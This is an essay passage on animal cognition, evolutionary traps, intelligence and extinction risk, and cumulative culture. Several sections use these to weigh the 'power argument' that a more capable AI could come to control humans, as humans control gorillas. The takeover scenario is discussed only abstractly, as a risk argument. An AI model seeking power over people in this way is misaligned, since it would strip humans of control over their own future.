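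Before the replication, Goumas and colleagues called the evidence that animals recognise humans as causal agents controversial, and it still is. This matters for the species analogy because the experiment comes closer than the water tests to showing whether an animal can trace an event back to a person it can't see. But even a clear success would have involved a person the crow had watched walk into the hide less than a minute or so earlier. A chimpanzee watching a building site sees no such short sequence connecting a person's arrival to the finished building.

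### Gravity, force and weight

Daniel Povinelli is as sceptical about apes' understanding of physics as he is about their understanding of minds. In *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000), he argued that chimpanzees notice regularities between events and act on them, but never explain them by unobservable things such as force. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Povinelli extended the argument to nonhuman animals in general. The underlying idea, as Seed, Hanus and Call describe it in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (2011), is that only humans reinterpret the relations they perceive in terms of more abstract ones, based on the roles things play. For example, a hole in a floor and a loose shelf look nothing alike, but they play the same role because neither will hold anything up.

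New Caledonian crows behave much as this view predicts. Taylor describes tests in which three of six crows learned to pull meat along a tube without letting it drop into a hole. They still succeeded when the researchers removed irrelevant features, such as a blue rim round the hole, when the hole was in a table instead of a tube, and when the tube was upside down and the hole was harmless, so they had learned more than a habit tied to one piece of equipment. But they failed with a tube that had two holes, only one of which had a base that would trap the meat. A crow that understood why meat falls should have seen at once that the base mattered. These crows had apparently learned that holes were bad without understanding why.

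A second set of experiments used a platform that released food when something pushed it down. Crows that had pushed it with their beaks would drop stones on it when it was out of reach. This could mean that they understood force, or only that they knew something had to touch the platform. Some tried to drop a feather. Neilands and colleagues, in *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* (2016), then gave crows a choice between heavy objects and objects too light to push the platform down. None of the crows that solved the problem preferred the heavy ones.

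Crows fail a test that human babies pass, in which they must learn about a cause purely by watching and then produce the effect themselves. In National Geographic's *Intelligent crows flunk causality test but babies pass*, Taylor speculates that this ability was one of the driving forces behind human success. It corresponds to going from seeing a barometer's needle fall to predicting what will happen if one pushes it.

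But results like these depend heavily on the equipment. Apes did much better with the tube when they could pull the food towards them instead of pushing it away, and every ape in one experiment passed when it didn't need a tool. Adult humans also fail one of the controls. They keep avoiding the hole when the tube is upside down and the hole can't trap anything, so the same behaviour in chimpanzees doesn't show that they don't understand gravity, as is sometimes concluded.

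Evidence about weight challenges Povinelli most directly, because he argued in 2012 that only humans have a causal understanding of it. *New Caledonian crows infer the weight of objects from observing their movements* (2019) reports that crows could judge which objects were heavy by watching them move in a breeze, without picking them up. A defender of Povinelli could answer that this is another regularity between things the crow can perceive, since objects that flutter are also easy to lift. Crows have felt weight in their beaks and seen things blow about, so they may not need a concept of weight that covers both. It is hard to think of any behaviour this answer couldn't explain, which is partly a weakness of the sceptical view and partly a difficulty with testing animals that can't describe their reasoning.

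Taylor proposes making the inference harder in small steps while changing as little else as possible. An animal would first have to infer that a hidden object exists, then that a hidden person or mechanism is producing an effect, and finally, in the same setting, that gravity is producing one. If it passed the first two tests and failed the third, researchers would have good reason to think the difficulty was the unobservable cause rather than the equipment. Taylor sees no evidence so far that New Caledonian crows reason about unobservable causes, but thinks it is too early to say that they can't.

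Even if Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli are right about every animal, a chimpanzee could in principle still learn that people make buildings. People and bricks are visible, so it could learn from watching a man that stacking bricks produces a wall, without any concept of force. The sceptical view would matter more for whether a chimpanzee could understand the reasons behind a building. Nobody can see a mortgage or a planning law, so an animal that could think only about relations between things it perceives could not understand them.

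### When a clue turns out to be worthless

Some of the strongest recent evidence that apes reason about what causes a clue comes from *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025), a study at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda. The researchers hid food and gave each chimpanzee a clue to where it was. After the chimpanzee chose a place, they gave it a second clue that pointed elsewhere and let it choose again. The chimpanzees tended to switch when the second clue was stronger than the first, for example when they saw food after only hearing a rattle, and to keep their first choice when the second clue was weaker.

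A chimpanzee might do this just by following whichever clue was more exciting. A harder test undermines the first clue without offering a new one. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a summary of a conference talk, describes such a test with 22 chimpanzees. A chimpanzee heard something rattle and chose that location. The experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In a visual version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a picture of an apple stuck to a screen or a clear screen with nothing on it. The chimpanzees were significantly more likely to switch to the other location after seeing the stone or the picture, and the effect was about as strong for sounds as for sights.

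A small calculation shows why the stone should matter. Suppose that the food is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, that food always rattles when someone shakes the box, and that there is a one in ten chance of a stone in the first box wherever the food is. If the first box rattles, then

P(food in first box | rattle) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91.

Once the stone appears, it accounts for the rattle whether or not there is food as well, and the probability falls back to

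P(food in first box | rattle, stone) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.5.

Even a weak clue favouring the second box now makes it the better bet. The University of St Andrews' *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs* reports that when a clue was discredited in this way, the chimpanzees turned to the next strongest one. A leaf makes no noise, so finding one is no reason to doubt that the rattle came from food. A chimpanzee that abandoned a box whenever anything other than the expected food came out would have reacted to the leaf as well.

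To do this, the chimpanzees had to connect a noise with something they couldn't see, then drop that connection when they found a different source. They were inferring a hidden cause, and doing so more flexibly than the crows did with their tubes. Jan Engelmann, a psychologist on the team, told Scientific American that none of the researchers had thought chimpanzees could do it. In the same article, *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Christopher Krupenye, who did not take part in the study, agrees that the animals seem to reflect on their evidence but leaves open what form their thoughts take, which may be mainly pictures.

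The study has little bearing on the dispute over unobservable causes. Apples and stones are visible objects that were inside a box, so Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli could accept the whole result and still deny that chimpanzees have any notion of force. A person shook the boxes and set up the misleading clues, but a chimpanzee did not have to work out that a person had caused anything. Realising that the experimenter had stuck the picture there on purpose would be a quite different understanding of the situation, and a chimpanzee could switch boxes without it.

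The chimpanzees also had to know beforehand that stones rattle and leaves don't. A zoo chimpanzee might weigh evidence about where the building next door came from just as well, but it couldn't suspect that people built it unless it knew that people can put up walls. It could learn that by watching keepers build a small shelter. A researcher could then add a second shelter overnight and see whether the chimpanzee went to the keepers when it wanted a third.

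## Human changes that animals misread or cannot trace

A chimpanzee could watch its keepers build a shelter from start to finish in a day, but most human activities that change animals' lives are harder to follow. Timber prices and insecticide factories, for example, can affect animals that never come within a hundred kilometres of a market or a factory. Researchers have hardly tested whether animals understand anything about such distant, collective processes. They have mostly studied how animals respond to the results, and how once-useful responses can fail.

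### How an evolutionary trap works

Newly hatched sea turtles crawl out of the sand at night. To find the sea, they head for the light of the open horizon, which for most of their history was over the water. Lamps along a built-up beachfront can now lead them inland, where exhaustion, dehydration or predators kill them.

This is an evolutionary trap, a human-made situation in which a response that used to serve an animal now harms it. The term goes back to *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (2002). A trap develops in four steps:

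1. A cue, such as light on the horizon, goes together with some benefit for so long that animals come to rely on it.
2. People change the surroundings, and the cue no longer leads to the benefit.
3. The animals go on following the cue.
4. Fewer of them survive or reproduce.

Some ecological traps are worse than others. *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (Robertson and Hutto, 2006) gives the hypothetical example of a bird that eats insects and settles wherever the leaves look fresh and green. Foresters spray part of the wood with an insecticide that kills the insects but leaves the foliage just as green. The bird is now equally likely to settle in either part, so the sprayed part is an "equal-preference" trap. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten, so that they look fresher than normal, the bird will prefer the part with no food, which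 makes it a "severe" trap.

A rough calculation shows how much the preference matters. If foresters spray a share a of the wood, and a bird is w times as likely to choose a sprayed hectare as an unsprayed one, the share of birds that settle in the sprayed part is

a·w / (a·w + 1 − a).

When a tenth of the wood is sprayed, an equal-preference trap (w = 1) catches a tenth of the birds, while a severe trap with w = 10 catches 53%.

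To demonstrate a trap, researchers must show that animals choose a bad option at least as readily as a better one and do worse with it. Finding many animals in a bad place isn't enough, since stronger rivals may have driven them out of better ones. Biologists once suspected that large exotic snails were a trap for snail kites, which are endangered birds of prey, because the kites often tried to eat them and young kites got less energy from them. *Experimental Test of Preferences for an Invasive Prey by an Endangered Predator* gave kites a choice and found no preference between the exotic and native species. The kites did prefer medium-sized snails to large ones, so the large exotic snails were probably not a trap.

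### Bottles, roads and plastic

In 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz came across male jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles in Western Australia. The males fly a metre or two above the ground in search of females, which are large, shiny, brown and flightless. Gwynne and Rentz put four stubbies, which are short brown beer bottles, on open ground. Crew reports in *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* that two of the bottles attracted males within half an hour, and four more males mounted bottles later. The males kept trying to mate until someone removed them, and ants attacked one as he tried. According to Scientific American's *Ignobel prize winner the beetle and the beer bottle*, the beetles ignored wine bottles of a different shade of brown. The stubbies also had small bumps around the base, which reflect light like the bumps on a female's wing cases.

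Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, write that the males ignored fertile females nearby, which would make this a severe trap. But the four-bottle experiment didn't include any females. The harm to the species is also uncertain. Mitchell (2016), in *Fluoro orange the new red light symbol for randy beetles*, reports that the bottles were not thought to threaten the species' survival, because so much of the bush has no bottles.

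The evidence on mayflies is much better. Light reflected from water is horizontally polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mainly from side to side. People can't normally see this, but many water insects use it to find water. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, studied mayflies that came out of a mountain stream near Budapest and laid their eggs on the road beside it. A female lays 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and none survive on asphalt.

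The researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted how many mayflies landed on a ten-centimetre square of each in 30 seconds. Over 14 counts on one evening, 530 landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil. Matt black cloth attracted almost none, though it was about as dark as the black plastic, so darkness alone did not attract the mayflies. The light from the black plastic was 55% polarised, compared with 9% for the cloth and 31% for the dry road. When the researchers held the black plastic upright, so that its reflections were no longer horizontally polarised, the mayflies did not swarm around it.

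This experiment identified the cue but didn't let the insects choose between the road and the stream. Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues (2018), in *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa*, came closer by putting trays of salad oil in five shades beside rivers in New York State. They caught 6,720 flies that breed in water. Two of the shades polarised light about as much as natural water does, and two polarised it more than natural water can. All seven fly families common enough to analyse tended to prefer the more strongly polarising trays, although in two the catch fell somewhat at the top of the range. A solar panel or a glass building may look more like water to these flies than a river does.

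The lamps and asphalt of a bridge over the Danube together led mayflies to lay their eggs on the road. Female *Ephoron virgo* mayflies fly upstream before laying, which makes up for the distance their eggs and larvae drift downstream. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* (Szaz, Horvath and colleagues, 2015) reports that the bridge's lamps drew the females up from the river. The asphalt under the lamps reflected polarised light, as water would, and the mayflies covered it with a layer of eggs and bodies several centimetres thick. In tests over the river, polarised light attracted five to ten times as many mayflies as unpolarised light of the same intensity.

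It is less clear why seabirds swallow plastic. Some species find prey partly by the smell of dimethyl sulfide, and *Exploiting common senses* describes evidence that plastic gives off the same chemical after a long time at sea. *Alterations in characteristics of plastic ingestion and decreasing body condition* attributes the smell to organisms that grow on the plastic. It also cites a 2010 survey of young short-tailed shearwaters washed up on Phillip Island, Australia, all of which had plastic in their guts. But *Anthropogenic Debris Ingestion by Avifauna in Eastern Australia* emphasises sight. Blue was the second most common colour of debris in the sea, yet birds seldom swallowed blue pieces, perhaps because they are hard to see against the water. The two explanations could both be right if birds find a patch of sea by smell and then pick out what they can see. Neither explanation shows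 that birds prefer plastic to food, so this may be an equal-preference trap.

*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) explains why animals often can't learn their way out of a trap. An animal can't learn from a mistake that kills it, or from a choice it makes only once. The mayfly *Ephoron virgo*, for example, swarms for a few hours as an adult and dies before morning. Learning can even create a trap. Gannets that follow fishing boats get easy meals of discarded fish, so they learn to keep following them, even though this food is unsuitable for their chicks.

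### Changes with no single cue

A mayfly on a road is at least responding to something in front of it. Animals often experience habitat loss, climate change and pollution as a shortage, a failed brood or a fight, with nothing to connect these to people. The cause may be something the animal can't sense, too slow or too far away, or it may give no feedback that an individual survives to learn from. It may also consist of human conventions, such as ownership and price.

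A lemur may watch men cut down the trees it feeds in, and could learn to associate people with the loss. But much of the harm from habitat loss comes later and from other lemurs. Hahn and colleagues describe a study of ring-tailed lemurs in two fragmented forests in Madagascar, in which the more crowded population had higher levels of stress hormones. These levels went together with more effort to find food, more encounters between groups and more aggression within them. Because the study compared only two forests, the difference could have other causes. If crowding was responsible, though, a lemur born after the clearance would experience the crowding and the shortage of food without knowing that people had caused them.

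Climate change is too slow for most animals to notice and comes from sources all over the world. Some animals also never see the harm it does. Many frogs, for example, lay their eggs in a pond and leave. If a warmer climate dries the pond out sooner and the tadpoles die, the mother never finds out, so she has no reason to choose a deeper pond next year. A frog that stayed would learn which ponds to avoid, but not why they had started drying out sooner.

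When a chemical enters the food chain, animals cannot trace the harm it does mainly because they cannot sense it. After the Second World War, farmers sprayed crops with the insecticide DDT. Small birds took it in with their food, and it built up to much higher levels in the peregrine falcons that ate them. The falcons' eggshells became so thin that many broke in the nest. To trace the cause, a falcon would have had to connect a broken egg with months of apparently normal meals, and those meals with fields it might never have visited. The British naturalist Derek Ratcliffe discovered the thinning in 1967 by weighing collectors' eggshells from before and after DDT came into use.

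A population can also adapt to a chemical without any animal learning anything. *Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?* gives the example of a lethal chemical that only animals with a certain mutation can break down. The others die, and later generations survive the chemical because they inherit the mutation.

Animals can't see conventions, such as the planning laws behind a building. Endangered bark beetles lay their eggs in logs that foresters have piled up at felling sites, and sawmills then kill the offspring. The logs look like any other dead wood, but they have an owner and a buyer. Robertson and Blumstein also list African wild dogs and leopards. Land near park borders is good habitat for them, except that hunters kill more of them there, and a leopard that sees a fence still can't see what the law allows on either side.

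Even so, animals can learn the effects of a convention if the feedback is good enough. Goumas and colleagues mention that some male red deer stay out of hunting areas during the hunting season, even though those areas have better food, and that these deer survive better. They have in effect learned the dates and boundaries set by the hunting rules, without needing to know that the rules exist.

### Wrong responses and missing concepts

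The experiments on traps measure responses. The 530 mayflies that landed on black plastic show which cue mayflies follow, but not what concepts they have or lack. This hardly matters for mayflies, because nobody thinks they have a concept of road building. It would matter for an elephant or a chimpanzee, because an animal can understand something and still respond to it wrongly.

People often fall into evolutionary traps too. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* treats the human appetite for sugar and fat as one, and *Evolution of the polycrisis* applies the concept to people surrounded by sugar. A nutritionist can know exactly why sugar tastes so good and how companies profit from selling it, and still eat too much of it. If researchers from another planet saw only what she ate, they might conclude that she had no idea what sugar was. The red deer could lead them to the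 opposite mistake, because the deer respond correctly to a hunting season they probably don't understand.

It is still plausible that animals have no concept of the processes that transform their habitats. If apes find it hard to tell what a person standing in front of them believes, they are unlikely to understand a timber market. But this is an inference from other abilities, and almost nobody has tested it. Goumas and colleagues also leave open whether failing to see people as causes makes animals more vulnerable to human activity. *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation* (2016) reports that even the sensory and cognitive mechanisms behind evolutionary traps are still poorly understood.

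Researchers should be able to test some of the obstacles separately. At a sanctuary with a stream, chimpanzees could watch a keeper close a gate that cuts off the water at once. Researchers could then see whether the chimpanzees go to the gate or the keeper when they next find the stream dry. Later versions could add a delay before the water stops, move the gate further away, or have the keeper close it out of sight. Chimpanzees that succeeded when the water stopped at once but failed when the delay was long would have the right kind of idea and lack only the means to apply it to slow changes. Failing every version would be some evidence of a deeper limit, though the chimpanzees might just not care much about the stream.

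### Harm that nobody intended

These cases matter most to the species analogy because they show that a process can transform a habitat without being aimed at the animals that live there, and without their being able to understand it. Whalers and poachers target animals, but the people who built the road near Budapest weren't thinking about mayflies. Asphalt kills mayfly eggs because of how it reflects light, which has nothing to do with why people use it.

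The road builders didn't understand what was happening either. Robertson and Blumstein point out that people are often unaware of the cues animals use, and that human senses can't detect some of them. So the stronger party can cause this kind of harm without being hostile or even knowing what it is doing. Good intentions don't always prevent it. People planted trees in the habitat of the endangered Be'er Sheva fringe-fingered lizard, and the trees gave predators somewhere to perch. The resulting trap wiped out one of the lizard's two remaining populations.

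Once people notice the problem, the remedy can be simple. A grid of white lines stops solar panels from attracting egg-laying insects, and lamps at the foot of a bridge keep mayflies near the water. A change in beer bottles may have accidentally helped the jewel beetles too. Later stubbies were mostly darker and had no bumps around the base, though Mitchell mentions a rumour that the brewery made the change to spare the beetles. Even so, rangers in Kalbarri National Park later saw dozens of males trying to mate with orange traffic cones, vehicle indicators and safety vests.

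These cases don't show how often side effects are harmful, because researchers who study traps look for harm and would have no reason to record the hawk that used a line of cars as cover. Still, they show that a powerful species can do serious damage without meaning to, so a superintelligence could be dangerous even if it didn't hate people.

People have also gone for long periods without recognizing the effects of their own actions. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as safe, non-flammable coolants for refrigerators, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases would drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. In 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply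 every spring. They could tell because the survey had measured it there since the 1950s.

People faced most of the same obstacles here that animals do. The gases were invisible and took decades to do their damage, and the worst damage appeared thousands of kilometres from most of the refrigerators, so nobody could have learned about it from owning one. People found the cause with scientific instruments, long records and the work of many specialists, and one person without any of these would have been as unlikely as a gorilla to discover it.

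An animal's failure to trace a slow, distant or invisible cause is weak evidence that it has a lower kind of mind, because a lone human would usually fail too. Understanding of conventions, such as ownership, is better evidence of a real difference. A child who has never seen a sawmill can understand that a pile of logs belongs to someone who plans to sell it, and no experiment has shown that any other animal can.

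## Whether intelligence decides which species prevails

The power argument assumes that humans control other species because they are more intelligent. If intelligence generally decides which species prevail, cleverer animals should also cope better with human activity. Biologists have tested this by comparing large numbers of species. More inventive birds seem to be faring better, but larger-brained mammals now have a higher risk of extinction.

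### Inventive birds and large-brained mammals

Ducatez, Sol and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioural plasticity is associated with reduced extinction risk in birds*, judged how flexible a species is by its innovations. They searched 204 ornithology journals for reports of birds eating something new or getting food in a new way, and collected more than 3,800. In one report, great cormorants at a wharf in New Zealand timed their fishing to the ferries, whose propellers confused the fish. Of the 8,641 species in the main analysis, 1,248 had at least one innovation on record. These species were at lower risk of extinction than the others, as classified by the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the main list of threatened species. Among them, the risk was lower for species with more innovations. Inventive species were also more likely to have stable or growing populations.

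Fewer people watch rare birds, so a species might look uninventive just because it is endangered. Ducatez and colleagues therefore controlled for the number of papers zoologists had published on each species and whether it lives in cities. They also controlled for body size, generation length, diet, habitat, migration and life on islands, and the association remained. However, the number of papers is only a rough guide to how many birdwatchers have looked at a species. The innovation counts are also rather noisy. Their repeatability for the same species in different regions was 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

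Inventiveness reduced the effect of habitat destruction on birds' extinction risk, but not the effect of overexploitation (mainly hunting and trapping) or invasive species. This makes sense, because a bird that has lost its usual food can try another, but finding new food doesn't protect it from hunters.

Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, compared 474 species by how large their brains are for their body size. They used path analysis, which separates a trait's direct effect on an outcome from effects that run through other traits. A large brain might protect a mammal directly, by making its behaviour more flexible. It might also harm it indirectly, because large brains take a long time to grow:

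larger brain → longer gestation and later weaning → higher extinction risk.

The study found the indirect harm but no direct benefit. In a model that included all the traits at once, gestation length had a coefficient of 0.49 (95% credible interval 0.08 to 1.05) and weaning age had one of 0.51 (0.16 to 0.81), where a positive number means a higher risk. Brain mass had a coefficient of 0.41, but its interval ran from −1.07 to 2.11. That range includes both a substantial direct benefit and a substantial direct harm, so the study can't rule out that large brains help mammals in some ways. A separate analysis of the 94 primates found a direct link between larger brains and higher risk.

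The sample covers about a tenth of mammal species, with too many primates and carnivores and too few rodents and bats. *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* (Asanbe, 2026) covered 314 species and found that brain mass was the most consistent predictor of risk across different threats. But absolute brain mass partly reflects body size, so this result is harder to interpret.

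### Why birds and mammals differ

Slow reproduction explains much of the difference. Suppose that 5% of the adults in two populations die naturally each year, and that enough young mature to replace 8% of the adults in one population and 30% in the other. Hunters can kill up to 3% of the first population a year before it shrinks, and up to 25% of the second. Intelligence can make up for only part of this gap. Sperm whales, for example, cut the whalers' strike rate by about 58%, which would let a population withstand roughly 2.4 times as much hunting effort, while faster breeding alone lets the second population withstand more than eight times as much as the first.

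Birds may partly avoid this drawback. In species with helpless chicks, the mother usually has help feeding them, and according to Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, larger brains in these birds aren't associated with fewer offspring.

The two groups also face different threats. Habitat destruction is the main one for birds, whereas 228 of the 273 mammals with a listed threat in Gonzalez-Voyer's sample suffered from hunting or other direct exploitation. The two studies nearly agree on hunting. Daniel Sol, who worked on the bird study, says in McGill University's *Innovative birds are less vulnerable to extinction* that the most innovative species have longer generation times, which makes them more vulnerable to hunting. A larger sample is needed to test whether large brains help mammals that face only habitat loss. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues had 40 such species, only 11 of them threatened,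 and found no clear effect of any trait.

Innovation and brain size may not measure the same thing. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* reports almost no correlation between them (r = −0.046) in 144 bird species that people have introduced outside their native range. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* tested 203 songbirds of 15 species. The species that were better at reaching hidden food had larger brains and more technical innovations in the wild, but learning ability and self-control were unrelated to either. The invasion study may therefore show that skill at getting food, a narrow kind of intelligence, helps birds invade new areas.

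Large brains used to be an advantage for mammals too. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when the climate was changing and humans were spreading across the world. The living species had brains 53% larger for their body size when the analysis allowed for differences between orders of mammals, such as carnivores and primates, but only 14% larger when it fully corrected for ancestry. Many of the small-brained species that died out belonged to related groups in South America and Australia, where animals had never met people before, so inexperience may account for some of the losses.

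Eric Abelson found a similar reversal among carnivores. Over 40 million years, a doubling of brain size went with considerably lower odds of extinction for most species, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*. He found the opposite in mammals alive today. He thinks humans have completely changed what makes a species likely to die out. This is evidence against the idea that being clever protects an animal from a much more powerful species, at least when the powerful species is hunting it.

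### Rats in cities and gorillas in parks

Rats do not need to understand people to live well among them. People have tried to reduce their numbers for centuries and now spend an estimated 500 million US dollars a year on it. Two rat species live on every continent except Antarctica. Richardson, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing rat numbers in cities are linked to climate warming*, estimated trends in 16 cities from 7 to 17 years of public sightings and inspections. Rats had increased in 11, including New York and Amsterdam, and declined in Tokyo, Louisville and New Orleans. The increases were larger in cities that had warmed more, had less vegetation and were more densely populated. Crowded cities also have more people to report rats, but other studies have found that public sightings match trapping results fairly well.

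The simplest form of the power argument's first premise, that humans largely control what happens to other species, is wrong about rats. Human activity shapes nearly everything about a city rat's life, but rats still live in cities even though most people would prefer them gone. Cities could probably control rats better by locking away food waste, but Richardson and colleagues say cities have mostly neglected this in favour of poison and traps. So a more intelligent species may fail to get what it wants because it would take too much effort, or because nobody organises the work.

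This is little comfort to people, because they breed slowly, like gorillas, rather than quickly, like rats. A human mother usually has one baby at a time and spends years raising it. Gorillas, the standard example in the power argument, do the same, and their recent fortunes have varied a great deal.

Mountain gorillas have done best. They numbered fewer than 620 in the 1980s, according to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026). The last complete total was 1,063. Virunga National Park's *A recent survey shows continued growth among the world’s last remaining population* lists 604 in the Virunga mountains and 459 in and around Bwindi, mostly in Uganda. Preliminary results from a new census show further growth, according to a Ugandan official quoted in Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).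 The IUCN moved mountain gorillas from "critically endangered" to "endangered" in 2018.

Their closest relatives, Grauer's gorillas, live in the lowlands and hills of the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. Fewer than 7,000 remain, after a decline of about 60% in roughly 20 years, or around 4.5% a year. Western lowland gorillas are much more numerous. In 2018 Samantha Strindberg and colleagues estimated their population at about 360,000, but found it was shrinking by 2.7% a year, which would halve it in about 25 years. The IUCN lists them as critically endangered.

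Mountain gorillas are doing better because they have rangers, vets, and governments that cooperate across borders, not because they are cleverer than other gorillas. Grauer's gorillas live among mines, expanding farms and armed conflict, but Senckenberg reports that their numbers have stayed fairly stable in some forests that local communities manage. This supports Bostrom's claim that gorillas depend on people, and shows that such dependence can lead to recovery in one place and collapse a few hundred kilometres away.

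The recovery is partly due to tourism. Tourists pay to see mountain gorillas, and Xinhua reports that nearby communities get a share of the money, so the gorillas have become a little like Butler's horses, which people look after because they are useful. But visitors can infect gorillas with human diseases, which the Ugandan official counts among the biggest threats. A conservationist who lives near Bwindi says in ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park to keep people out* (2026) that the number of gorillas is increasing but their forest is not. Senckenberg gives mountain gorillas a recovery score of only 25%, where 100% would be full recovery across their natural range, and warns that the gains could quickly reverse if protection stopped. Few people would consider a position like the mountain gorillas' a good outcome for humanity.

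### How apes and toddlers compare

People have power over gorillas, but this doesn't show that they got it because a person is more intelligent than a gorilla. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tests included keeping track of a reward under moving cups, choosing the larger of two amounts, and using a noise to work out where something was hidden. The social tests included following a person's gaze and copying how someone opened a tube.

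On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees were both right about 68% of the time, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tests, the children scored about 74% and the apes between 33% and 36%. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of test. Herrmann and colleagues proposed instead that humans have evolved special social skills, which let children learn from other people and so take part in a culture. By this account, many of the abilities that human adults have and apes lack come from years of using those skills.

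The comparison has some weaknesses. Most of the apes were older than the children, who would later far outperform them on physical problems too. The testers were human, so the social tests might have been harder for the apes even if they were just as sociable as the children. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* objects more generally that such comparisons confuse the effects of species and upbringing, since the children grew up in families and the apes usually didn't. This could account for some of the social gap, but it can't explain why the children did no better than chimpanzees on the physical tests. At two and a half, the average child evidently doesn't have a large general advantage over a chimpanzee.

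### Cumulative culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that cumulative culture explains human dominance better than individual brainpower does. Cumulative culture is knowledge and technology that people improve over generations, beyond what one individual could invent. Most people can learn to use Arabic numerals, for example, but few would have invented them.

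Some of Henrich's best evidence comes from explorers who lost their supplies. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek in central Australia. The local Yandruwandha people ate the spore cases of nardoo, a fern. These contain an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1 unless they are prepared properly. The explorers copied only part of the preparation and grew weaker although they were eating plenty. Burke and Wills died, while King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers had the same kind of brain as their hosts and a strong motive to use it, but they had missed some details of the preparation that earlier generations had worked out.

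A group can also lose technology without any change in its members' brains. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Inuit in the far northwest of Greenland. The survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows, and they did not reinvent them. About forty years later, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how to make both again.

Henrich published a model of such losses in 2004. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, by an amount that depends on how hard the skill is to copy (α). People's attempts also vary (β), so a few learners do better than their teacher. With N learners, the group's average skill changes in each generation by

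Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The skill improves only if the number of learners, N, is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). The group needs about 83 learners when α is five times β, and about 1,670 when it is eight times β. Archaeologists and anthropologists dispute how well real societies fit the model, but it shows how people with the same brains could build better boats in a large population than in a small one.

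Individual intelligence still matters in a species with cumulative culture. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, and none has learned to run a shop or repair a bicycle. This counts against a comment under the LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, which claims that a human and a chimpanzee have virtually the same individual intelligence and that humans are just better at imitating. Culture requires a brain that can learn such skills, and it also helped produce that brain. Henrich himself thinks that culture and the human brain evolved together. Cooking, for instance, made food easier to digest, which left more energy for a large brain.

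People also disagree about when humans became powerful. In a passage quoted under the same post, the writer David Chapman says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that technology began to make a large difference only a few thousand years ago. That date is probably too late. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* links declines in large animal populations to the spread of *Homo sapiens* rather than to climate, and these declines began long before farming. Chimpanzees have never done anything comparable. But the early hunters already had spears, fire and knowledge from earlier generations, so the older date fits Henrich's explanation as well as it fits one based on brains.

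### Whether power comes from technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reject the usual drawing that ranks species by intelligence, such as Urban's staircase. In their view, intelligence is not well defined as a comparison between species and cannot be measured on a single scale. They think the property that matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment.

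Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a comparison of modern humans with their distant ancestors. The two differ little in biology, yet modern humans can alter the planet's climate. Knowledge, tools and technology account for the difference, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that humans are powerful because of their technology rather than their intelligence.

Comparing ancient and modern people shows that technology increases human power, but it can't show whether intelligence matters, because both groups have much the same brains. That requires comparing humans with other species that had as much time. Chimpanzees had the same few hundred thousand years and produced no engines. Technology is probably the more immediate cause of human power, and intelligence, together with the ability to learn from others, is probably part of the reason humans have technology.

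The power argument also doesn't require intelligence to be measured on a single scale, as Russell points out in his reply to Kevin Kelly. An AI would need to be better than people only at whatever leads to power, such as science, engineering, persuasion and planning. It could be worse at other things, such as judging wine.

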